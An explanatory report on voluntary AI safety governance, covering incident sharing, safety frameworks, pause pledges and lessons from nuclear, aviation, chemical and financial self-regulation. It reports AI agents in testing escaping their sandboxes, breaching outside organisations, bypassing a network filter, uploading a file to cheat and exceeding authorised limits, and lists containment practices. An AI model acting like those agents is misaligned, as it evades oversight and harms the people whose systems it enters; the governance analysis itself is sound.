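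OpenAI is the clearer case of a missed opportunity. If it had told the other Forum members in late May that agents under test were finding ways onto the internet, Anthropic might have checked its own tests eight weeks earlier. But OpenAI could hardly have passed on a warning when its own leaders had not understood its significance. A sharing agreement depends on each member having staff who can recognise an incident, and the Forum's published description of the agreement doesn't define when a member should share.

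### What changed afterwards?

OpenAI changed its internal rules first. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. The company is also setting out who decides when to stop a test and when to notify affected parties. It claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, after missing the original signals.

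On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents in which its models behave in unintended ways, along with six cases it had not reported before. It intends to disclose some incidents before it finishes investigating them. Researchers refer cases to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further, so outsiders still depend on the company's judgement of which incidents matter. OpenAI noted that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards, and said it would work with other developers and regulators on more objective criteria.

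Anthropic suspended its cyber tests the day it found the first evidence. It planned to monitor test environments more closely and tighten oversight of outside testers, and it urged other developers to conduct similar reviews, according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*. These steps are sensible, but each company took them separately.

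The nearest thing to shared guidance on isolating test environments came from the US government. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents during training and testing. NIST's contribution came from CAISI, whose name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the main recommendations. Developers should:

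- give agents access only to what their task requires, and route any network traffic through a monitored gateway;
- try to defeat the controls themselves before relying on them;
- place tripwires that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area;
- confirm that containment works before restarting agents after an incident;
- share incidents and near-misses voluntarily with NIST's centre and the National Security Agency, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

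According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should also design controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes. That assumption would have been useful to both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose test environments failed in different ways.

The practices appeared 87 days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick for official guidance, but the incidents were only part of the reason. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the work to a recommendation in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan and to the NIST workshop in May, so officials had started before the incidents became public.

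The Frontier Model Forum and UK AISI do not appear to have published comparable guidance. The Frontier Model Forum published a brief on security practices for AI agents in June, before the incidents came to light, but its list of publications in September had no title on isolating test environments. It has since released a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which addresses a different problem. UK AISI has instead contributed evidence, reporting in August that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations.

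### Should incident reports be confidential or public?

The Forum argues that companies will share less if a report can lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or a loss of competitive advantage. It therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from formal reporting to governments, so that a company doesn't trigger a legal duty by warning a competitor. Aviation's confidential reporting systems rest on similar reasoning. The fear of legal consequences is realistic, since by late August Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

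Confidentiality may matter most for near-misses, which have no victim to make them public. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argued that these are the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. SAFE (the Shared AI Findings Exchange), proposed by an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, would let companies report incidents and near-misses in confidence, require timely notice to anyone affected, and turn the findings into published guidance. It would cover many more organisations than the Forum's agreement, but it was still a draft in August.

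The events of 2026 are also good evidence for public reporting. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review after the same incident. Nothing on the public record indicates that a confidential warning through the Forum prompted either discovery. Hugging Face is not a Forum member, so it could not have received such a warning. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" in OpenAI's first public statement on the breach (OpenAI, 2026).

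Public pressure also led OpenAI to release more detail. After industry executives demanded a fuller account (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026), OpenAI renewed its promise of a technical report, which it published in August. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but only from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The missed warnings of May and June fell outside that period, so the public account of them comes largely from OpenAI.

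Timing is also in dispute. The Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies have to explain the cause before they have investigated it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, took a different view when he apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

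The two positions are compatible if companies send a short notice first and the analysis later. A victim needs to know immediately which systems an agent entered, even if nobody can yet explain why. Competitors need enough technical detail to check for the same fault, but some of that detail would be dangerous to publish before others had fixed the fault. The public can be told a little later, but the company's convenience should not determine the delay. The case for confidentiality is therefore much weaker after an agent has entered someone else's system than after a near-miss.

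Even for near-misses, complete secrecy makes it impossible to judge whether sharing works. One of the cases OpenAI disclosed in September dated from October 2025, when a model being tested uploaded a file to an outside website to cheat. The Forum's agreement was already in force, but the public doesn't know whether OpenAI told the other members at the time. The Forum could publish how many reports members make each year, and how soon after each event, without revealing technical details.

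## Do companies follow guidance that is not enforced?

Companies follow some guidance that is not enforced. They usually keep promises that help them sell products, such as describing what a new model can do. There is much less evidence that they keep promises that cost money and attract little attention, such as protecting model weights from disloyal staff. No public study appears to have checked whether the Frontier Model Forum's members follow its technical reports, so the evidence comes from promises that companies made to governments and from their own safety frameworks.

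### How well did companies keep the White House commitments?

Sixteen companies had signed the 2023 White House commitments by July 2024, when Apple joined. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using their wording. The promise to guard model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company keeps the weights in a secure environment, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

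Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had had only five months to show results. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may not be the cause, because the researchers suspect that the first signatories already worked in ways that suited the commitments, and one indicator is scored largely on membership itself.

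| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Publish reports on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
| Give priority to research on societal risks | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models, inside and outside the company | 35% |
| Help with society's great problems | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Guard unreleased model weights | 17% or 23% |

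The top score is somewhat inflated because companies that make no sound or images got full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment. There are two figures for model weights because the paper gives the software company Palantir 0% in one place and 100% in another. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment, including Meta and Nvidia. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the promise never suited them.

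The individual indicators are more informative than the averages. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they gave the government non-public information, and only those two could show that their red-teaming covered all the risks listed in the commitments.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company that guards its weights well and says nothing about it therefore gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements quiet. But at least one company met almost every indicator, so the others could probably disclose more.

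The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for modest steps where a commitment was vaguely worded. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also has no measurements from before the companies signed, so it can't show how much the commitments changed their behaviour. The researchers suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, setting out what they did about each part of it.

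### Who published a safety framework, and how firm are the promises?

The Seoul commitments included one easily checked promise, to publish a safety framework by February 2025. By METR's count, eight of the 20 signatories had not done so ten months after the deadline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, names six of them: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two appear to be IBM and Samsung. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026.

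The SaferAI researchers also scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach.

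This study measures how specific and firm a company's promises are, so "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Most of the frameworks let the company decide whether to pause. None of the 12 frameworks includes a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. A high score doesn't mean that the company keeps its promises or that its thresholds are sensible, and a company with good internal practices but few specific written promises would score badly.

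xAI shows how far a framework and a company's conduct can diverge. The company had promised to share the results of its evaluations, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for cyber capabilities in xAI's draft framework. When SaferAI's researchers compared the draft with the final version, published that August, they found that xAI had removed those thresholds. They don't establish why. xAI may have decided that the thresholds were badly designed, but without a published explanation nobody outside the company can tell a correction from a retreat.

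### What do the Future of Life Institute's grades add?

The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' conduct as well as their promises. For its summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using company documents, press reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta received a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

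Two findings concern the testing practices in the Frontier Model Forum's guidance. None of the nine companies had run a trial with human participants to find out how much its flagship model would help someone cause harm. These trials are the most realistic test in the guidance, but the Forum treats them as a late step for some models only, so their absence doesn't prove that a company ignored the guidance. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after its staff had been using a model widely for some time, which was too late to prevent any risks the model posed inside the company during that period.

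The institute cannot verify what companies tell it, and it let each reviewer decide how much weight to give each indicator. A C+ in the index is therefore not comparable with a score of 34% from SaferAI. The rankings are similar, with Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places in all three studies. But all three depend heavily on what companies disclose, so they would probably produce similar rankings even if the leaders were more open than their competitors but no safer.

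### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

Anthropic's original 2023 policy contained one of the strongest promises any developer had made. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

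The promise already had an exception before 2026. Version 2.2 (May 2025) allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the reasoning that its own models would then add little to the overall risk. In that case, Anthropic would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap and risk reports that outsiders review. It also contains industry-wide recommendations and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

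Anthropic argued mainly that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, it would lose influence and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The industry had also not reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the company wanted to replace an on-or-off trigger with more flexible responses. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

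Critics focused on the effect on the rest of the industry. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. The SaferAI researchers credited Anthropic for explaining its change publicly and at length, and contrasted this with unexplained revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind.

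Anthropic's argument is reasonable but incomplete. A pause by one of several leading developers might reduce the total risk very little, and would certainly hurt that developer a great deal. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company that made it. Officials and customers now have reason to be cautious about other companies' pledges, even if the people who wrote them were sincere.

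### When did companies hold back?

A few months later, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work they could have continued. The first pauses followed the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). For two weeks, OpenAI also suspended reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests and, for several weeks,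 paused its riskier training environments, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The next pause was broader. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). About a week later, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

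These decisions are evidence that a company can stop even when its competitors don't. OpenAI gave up a planned release, and the August pause was consistent with its framework's rule on safeguards during development. However, California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so this was not a pure test of voluntary restraint.

The circumstances also made it easier to stop. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems, state attorneys general were asking questions, and another breach would have been very damaging. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold it. The original Anthropic pledge was meant for a harder case, in which a model crosses a dangerous threshold, nothing has yet gone wrong, and customers would buy it. We can infer little from the pauses of 2026 about what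 a company would do in that case.

### Why can a company gain by cutting corners?

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each about to release a model. Each can take care, or cut corners and release sooner. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better for the company. A's result comes first in each pair.

| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

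Both companies would do better if both took care (3 each) than if both cut corners (2 each). But A gains a point by cutting corners whatever B does. Its result rises from 3 to 4 if B takes care, and from 1 to 2 if B cuts corners. B is in the same position, so both cut corners and get 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic argues, roughly, that if it paused alone it would get the 1.

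If the companies expect to keep competing, being able to see whether the other is cutting corners can change the result. For example, B might take care until it discovers that A has been cutting corners, and then do the same. If A takes care over ten releases, it gets 30 points. If it cuts corners and B finds out after the first release, A gets 4 points once and 2 points nine times, or 22 in total. If B needs six releases to find out, A gets 32. A scores higher by taking care only if B would notice within four releases, and only if neither company expects the tenth release to be the last. This is a practical reason for companies to disclose how they test their models, even when there is no penalty for failing to do so.

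Other pressures can change the payoffs within a single release. In the next table, a company that cuts corners loses 2 points because customers refuse to buy from it, or 1.5 points because an insurer charges it a premium. In the last row, the government threatens a strict law that will take 2 points from both companies if either cuts corners.

| Pressure | A's result if B takes care: care / cut corners | A's result if B cuts corners: care / cut corners | A's better choice |
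|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 4 | 1 / 2 | Cut corners |
| Customers refuse to buy | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 | Take care |
| Insurer charges more | 3 / 2.5 | 1 / 0.5 | Take care |
| Threat of a law for both | 3 / 2 | −1 / 0 | Do what B does |

Customers and insurers make care the better choice by penalizing only the company that cuts corners. The penalty has to exceed the one point that the company gains, so a premium of half a point wouldn't change its choice. Customers and insurers also need to know what the company is doing. The White House scores fit this pattern. Every company reported what its models can do, which customers want to know. The lowest score was for protecting model weights, which customers can't easily check. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers couldn't see the security arrangements either.

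By contrast, the threat of a law for all companies can preserve good behaviour between companies that trust each other, but it may not restore it once that trust has gone. If company A expects company B to take care, A should take care too, because cutting corners would bring in the law. If A expects B to cut corners, A may as well do the same, because the law is coming anyway.

The companies' public positions on pausing resemble this last case. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each position depends on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others can verify. None of the companies promised to pause first or said what would trigger or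 end a pause.

Clauses in safety frameworks that refer to competitors carry a similar risk. SaferAI's researchers warn that when companies measure their risk against their competitors', one company that lowers its standards lowers the baseline for the rest. But the Frontier Model Forum has argued that a fixed threshold can put a careful company at a disadvantage if others ignore it. Both concerns are valid, and a company acting alone can't resolve them.

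The tables cover only the two companies. A serious accident would also harm people who had no part in the decision, so even the level of care that suits both companies best may be too low for the public. A legal penalty can close part of that gap, but its size has to reflect the chance of getting caught. If a regulator detects one violation in five, the penalty must be worth more than 5 points to outweigh a gain of 1 point. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with what a leading developer could earn by releasing a model early, so the publicity from a case might deter the company more than the fine would.

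## What have nuclear power, aviation, chemicals and finance learned about industry-led safety?

Industry-led safety has worked best where someone outside the company checks its conduct and the company faces consequences for falling short. Nuclear power, aviation, chemicals and finance all have programmes in which companies help write their own rules. Air travel became much safer under one of these programmes, but chemical companies that joined another improved more slowly than those that didn't.

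| US programme | Who writes the guidance | Who pays | What stands behind it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (1979) | The institute and its member utilities | Utilities | Peer pressure, insurance and a separate regulator | Fewer unplanned shutdowns, for several reasons |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team (1997) | Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government | Participants and government | A regulator that can make measures compulsory | Fatality risk fell by 83% in ten years, for several reasons |
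| Responsible Care, chemicals (1988) | A trade association | Member companies | Very little at first, outside audits later | Members improved more slowly than non-members in the 1990s |
| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (2007) | The authority, with government approval | Member firms | Fines, expulsion and a government supervisor | Some repeat misconduct persists |

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that utilities had to do more than obey the government's rules, and urged them to "set and police" their own standards of excellence. The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

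INPO and its members write performance objectives that go beyond the legal minimum, and INPO sends teams to check whether plants meet them. The *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in May 2026 with a section by INPO, describes the process. INPO visits each plant about every two years. For a full review, a team of roughly 18 to 25 experts examines areas from maintenance to fire protection and watches the operators handle a simulated emergency. A smaller team comes midway between full reviews and rates the plant from 1 to 5. It presents the results to the utility's chief executive, often with hunches about problems that have not yet affected performance.

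Between visits, INPO staff study operating data from every plant for subtle signs of decline. INPO gives weaker plants more attention and, if necessary, a recovery plan. Jeff Place, an INPO executive vice president, said in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that almost 70% of plants were in the category needing the least attention. INPO wants 90% of plants in that category by 2030.

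The utilities pay for INPO, and their chief executives sit on its board. About 60 people on loan from the industry work alongside its 300 staff. Each chief executive has a reason to be strict with the others, because the public tends to judge nuclear power as a whole. Without that incentive, these ties could easily have produced lenient reviews. As the NRC has described it, the industry oversees INPO while giving it the authority to press individual members to change.

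INPO has no legal power over utilities, and its pressure has not always been enough on its own. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, describes one such case. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the utility's board, and the company's top two executives left the following year.

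The NRC does its own inspections and can fine utilities. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's reviews instead of its own inspections. NRC inspectors based at the plants had to read INPO's reports, compare the findings with their own, and make sure the utility had reported any significant safety problem to the NRC. The inspectors could not keep the reports or use them as grounds for enforcement.

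However, the NRC had reduced one type of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. In the two years before GAO's report, it had also dropped about 12 safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry. One concerned relief valves with the wrong settings at three plants. The utilities received INPO's warning, but the public was less well informed because INPO's reports are confidential, while the NRC's notices are public. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when they repeated INPO's warnings.

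INPO's work connects directly to regulation in one area, the accreditation of training programmes. Panels of five people, at least three from outside the nuclear utilities, decide every six years whether to renew a programme's accreditation. They can also put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The NRC may observe the panels and checks each year that the process satisfies the NRC's training rule. This is a form of co-regulation, in which the industry does the detailed work and a public authority supervises it.

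INPO reports that unplanned and extended shutdowns have become much rarer and safety systems more reliable. Nobody can say how much of this INPO caused, because every utility that operates a US power reactor belongs to it, which leaves no non-members for comparison. Utilities also had other reasons to improve, since the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and a utility loses money whenever a reactor stops. Place himself gives the utilities most of the credit.

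Peer review can also miss a serious fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. INPO began special reviews for this kind of corrosion in 2003.

Britain connects industry guidance to regulation differently. The Safety Directors' Forum, which brings together senior safety managers from the country's nuclear operators, publishes good practice guides on subjects such as safety cases. British law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors usually begin by asking whether an operator follows "relevant good practice". An industry guide can help show what that practice is, but the regulator decides whether the guide is good enough for the case at hand. An operator may use another method if it can show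 an inspector that the result is at least as safe, so the forum doesn't need to punish operators that ignore its guides.

### Aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

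The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with a programme for reporting mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no reason to punish them, took over the reports. The FAA pays for the system, and NASA removes anything that identifies the person reporting. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the person reports them promptly, so pilots benefit from reporting their mistakes.

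The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) works to prevent accidents by studying data from ordinary flights as well as crashes. Its analysts can notice, for example, that approaches to a particular runway are becoming too fast. Industry, labour and government organisations founded CAST in 1997, according to Higgins in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*. They decided early on that airlines would share safety data and not compete on safety. Participation is voluntary and includes the regulator, which the trade magazine ISHN credits with helping members see how a change in one part of the system would affect the rest.

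Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes an agreement that also connects the shared data with official accident investigations. When a US airline has an accident in the United States, investigators can discuss it with the people who run the data system. The system's industry co-chair expected this to help CAST develop better remedies.

CAST aimed to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years. The FAA reports that the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and attributes this to CAST's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. These causes are hard to separate because they overlap. For example, CAST recommended early on that airliners be fitted with equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and the FAA also made this equipment compulsory. CAST may deserve credit for choosing the right measure,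 the FAA for making sure every airline adopted it, and the manufacturers for inventing the equipment.

Higgins puts the risk of death for a passenger on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. Fatal crashes are now so rare that a single one can change the statistics considerably. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near that airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years. The FAA already had the data, but nobody acted on the pattern in time. The agency has since been analysing other airports with helicopter routes near airline traffic, according to its *Air Carrier Roundtable Readout*. It is also adding AI to the shared data system to help analyse large amounts of information.

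### Chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1988 the industry's main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and required every member to take part. The association wrote codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. Companies paid for their own improvements and assessed their own progress.

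In a study published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked by checking whether its members improved faster than companies that had not joined. They used government records of toxic emissions from more than 3,000 US chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more harmful chemicals and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business, because larger plants and some kinds of production naturally release more.

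Members were improving more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. A company could join, benefit somewhat from the programme's reputation, and leave the expensive improvements to others.

The study doesn't prove that joining made companies worse, because members may have differed from non-members in ways that the emissions records don't capture. Routine emissions are also a poor guide to the chance of another Bhopal. But comparing members with non-members provides better evidence than a falling accident rate across a whole industry. Total emissions could have fallen because of new laws or better equipment, and the association could have claimed the credit.

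The association, now the American Chemistry Council, made the programme stricter in the 2000s. It began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, and it started publishing measures of individual companies' performance. King and Lenox's findings therefore apply to the earlier version, in which companies largely checked themselves.

Government rules for the industry have also had problems. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined a federal programme to protect high-risk chemical facilities from theft and sabotage. The government set 18 security objectives and let each facility choose how to meet them. But it did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and its legal authority to run the programme expired in 2023.

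### Finance

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that regulates more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. It took its present form in 2007, but US law has provided for self-regulation by brokers since the 1930s. Most firms that sell securities to the public must join. Their fees provide most of FINRA's income, although its board has more public representatives than industry ones.

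FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and disciplines those that break the rules. It can fine people, suspend them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most changes to the rules, inspects FINRA itself and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm that dislikes a rule cannot leave FINRA and keep selling to the public. Some people want to copy FINRA for AI because it combines industry funding with legal force.

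FINRA's effect on investors is difficult to measure because there is no similar group of US brokers outside its reach, but the misconduct records it publishes show some of its limits. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found work in the industry again within a year. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. FINRA has the power to bar people from the industry, but these findings suggest it may not use that power often enough.

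The payment card industry enforces security standards without a government supervisor. Banks and card companies developed a common standard for everyone who handles card data, because one careless shop could expose customers of many banks. The requirements are detailed, and outside companies scan networks for weaknesses. When researchers tested the scanners, they found that some regularly missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses could obtain a certificate. An industry that requires outside checks also has to make sure that the companies doing them are competent.

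### Which conditions matter, and does frontier AI meet them?

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons for AI, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. They argue that voluntary programmes can help govern frontier AI by using companies' expertise and resources. But they chose two industries where such programmes have been important to improving safety. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a useful counterexample, because it disappointed even though it had the industry's support and a disaster to motivate it.

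Mitch and colleagues looked for conditions of success across seven US regimes, including those for nuclear plants, the electricity grid, medical records and payment cards. The regimes deal mainly with security, but the incentives are often similar to those in safety: a company pays for protection, while other people suffer much of the harm if it fails. Four elements mattered in every case:

- an organisation with enough authority, money and expertise to lead;
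- clear requirements;
- a way to verify that companies meet them;
- consequences for those that don't.

Regimes had more compliance gaps when any of these was weak. The researchers also recommend matching requirements to a company's risk and capacity, and involving companies openly. Public data on security was too limited for them to tell which regimes protected people best, so their conclusions are more about compliance than about harm.

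The safety cases suggest another condition, that companies must suffer from one another's failures. Frontier AI partly satisfies it. The Frontier Model Forum has only six member companies, compared with FINRA's thousands, so their leaders can easily put pressure on one another. An AI accident could also bring strict rules for every developer. But a customer who loses confidence in one AI company can move to another the same day, so a competitor's accident may also be good for business. American utilities in 1979, by contrast, mostly sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state regulators. They gained little when another utility's reactor had to shut down, and they could often recover the cost of safety from customers.

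Companies can more easily agree not to compete on safety when safety doesn't limit the product they are selling. Airlines cooperate on safety even though they compete fiercely for passengers. An airline can install a ground-warning system and still offer the same flights, but safety may require a frontier AI developer to delay its best model or remove an ability that customers want.

The nuclear industry is beginning to face a similar problem. Place told Gallier that new reactor companies want to protect their designs, and that INPO is preparing non-disclosure agreements so it can talk to some of them. INPO has had little contact with others, particularly developers of very small reactors. INPO has worked well for utilities for more than four decades, but it may find it harder to get start-ups to share what they know.

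Outside verification is another condition that frontier AI meets only in part. The US health department at first relied mainly on healthcare organisations to assess their own protection of medical records, but found widespread failures when it began auditing a sample. The Defense Department had a similar experience with contractors that vouched for their own cybersecurity, and now requires independent assessments of many of them. Both cases are good reasons not to rely on an AI company's description of its own safeguards. METR, UK AISI and others do test some models, but the developers usually decide how much access to give them. INPO's teams, by contrast, visit every nuclear plant and watch the operators at work.

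Verification also needs enough staff. The number of US investigators responsible for medical privacy fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, even as complaints and data breaches rose. At one point, only 60 investigators covered more than a million organisations. Frontier AI is easier to oversee in this respect because a small team can know its handful of developers well. But inspectors would still need scarce technical skills, and the developers are competing to hire the same people.

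In the electricity industry, some companies did not fully follow reliability standards that carried no penalties. The industry had set up a voluntary organisation, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write the standards after a 1965 blackout cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. NERC itself asked for legal backing, and after a larger blackout in 2003, Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005. This did not guarantee that the standards would be strict enough. Mitch and colleagues report that the industry-written rules on cybersecurity still fell short of leading practice in a 2019 review.

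The Frontier Model Forum is closer to the early NERC than to FINRA, because a company faces no penalty for ignoring its technical reports. Mitch and colleagues expect a voluntary certification scheme run by AI companies to have the same weakness. Companies would have little incentive to join, and the organisers might lower the requirements to attract them. The scheme would benefit from engineers' knowledge, and companies might take rules they had written themselves more seriously, but the researchers still rate its likely security and compliance as medium to low.

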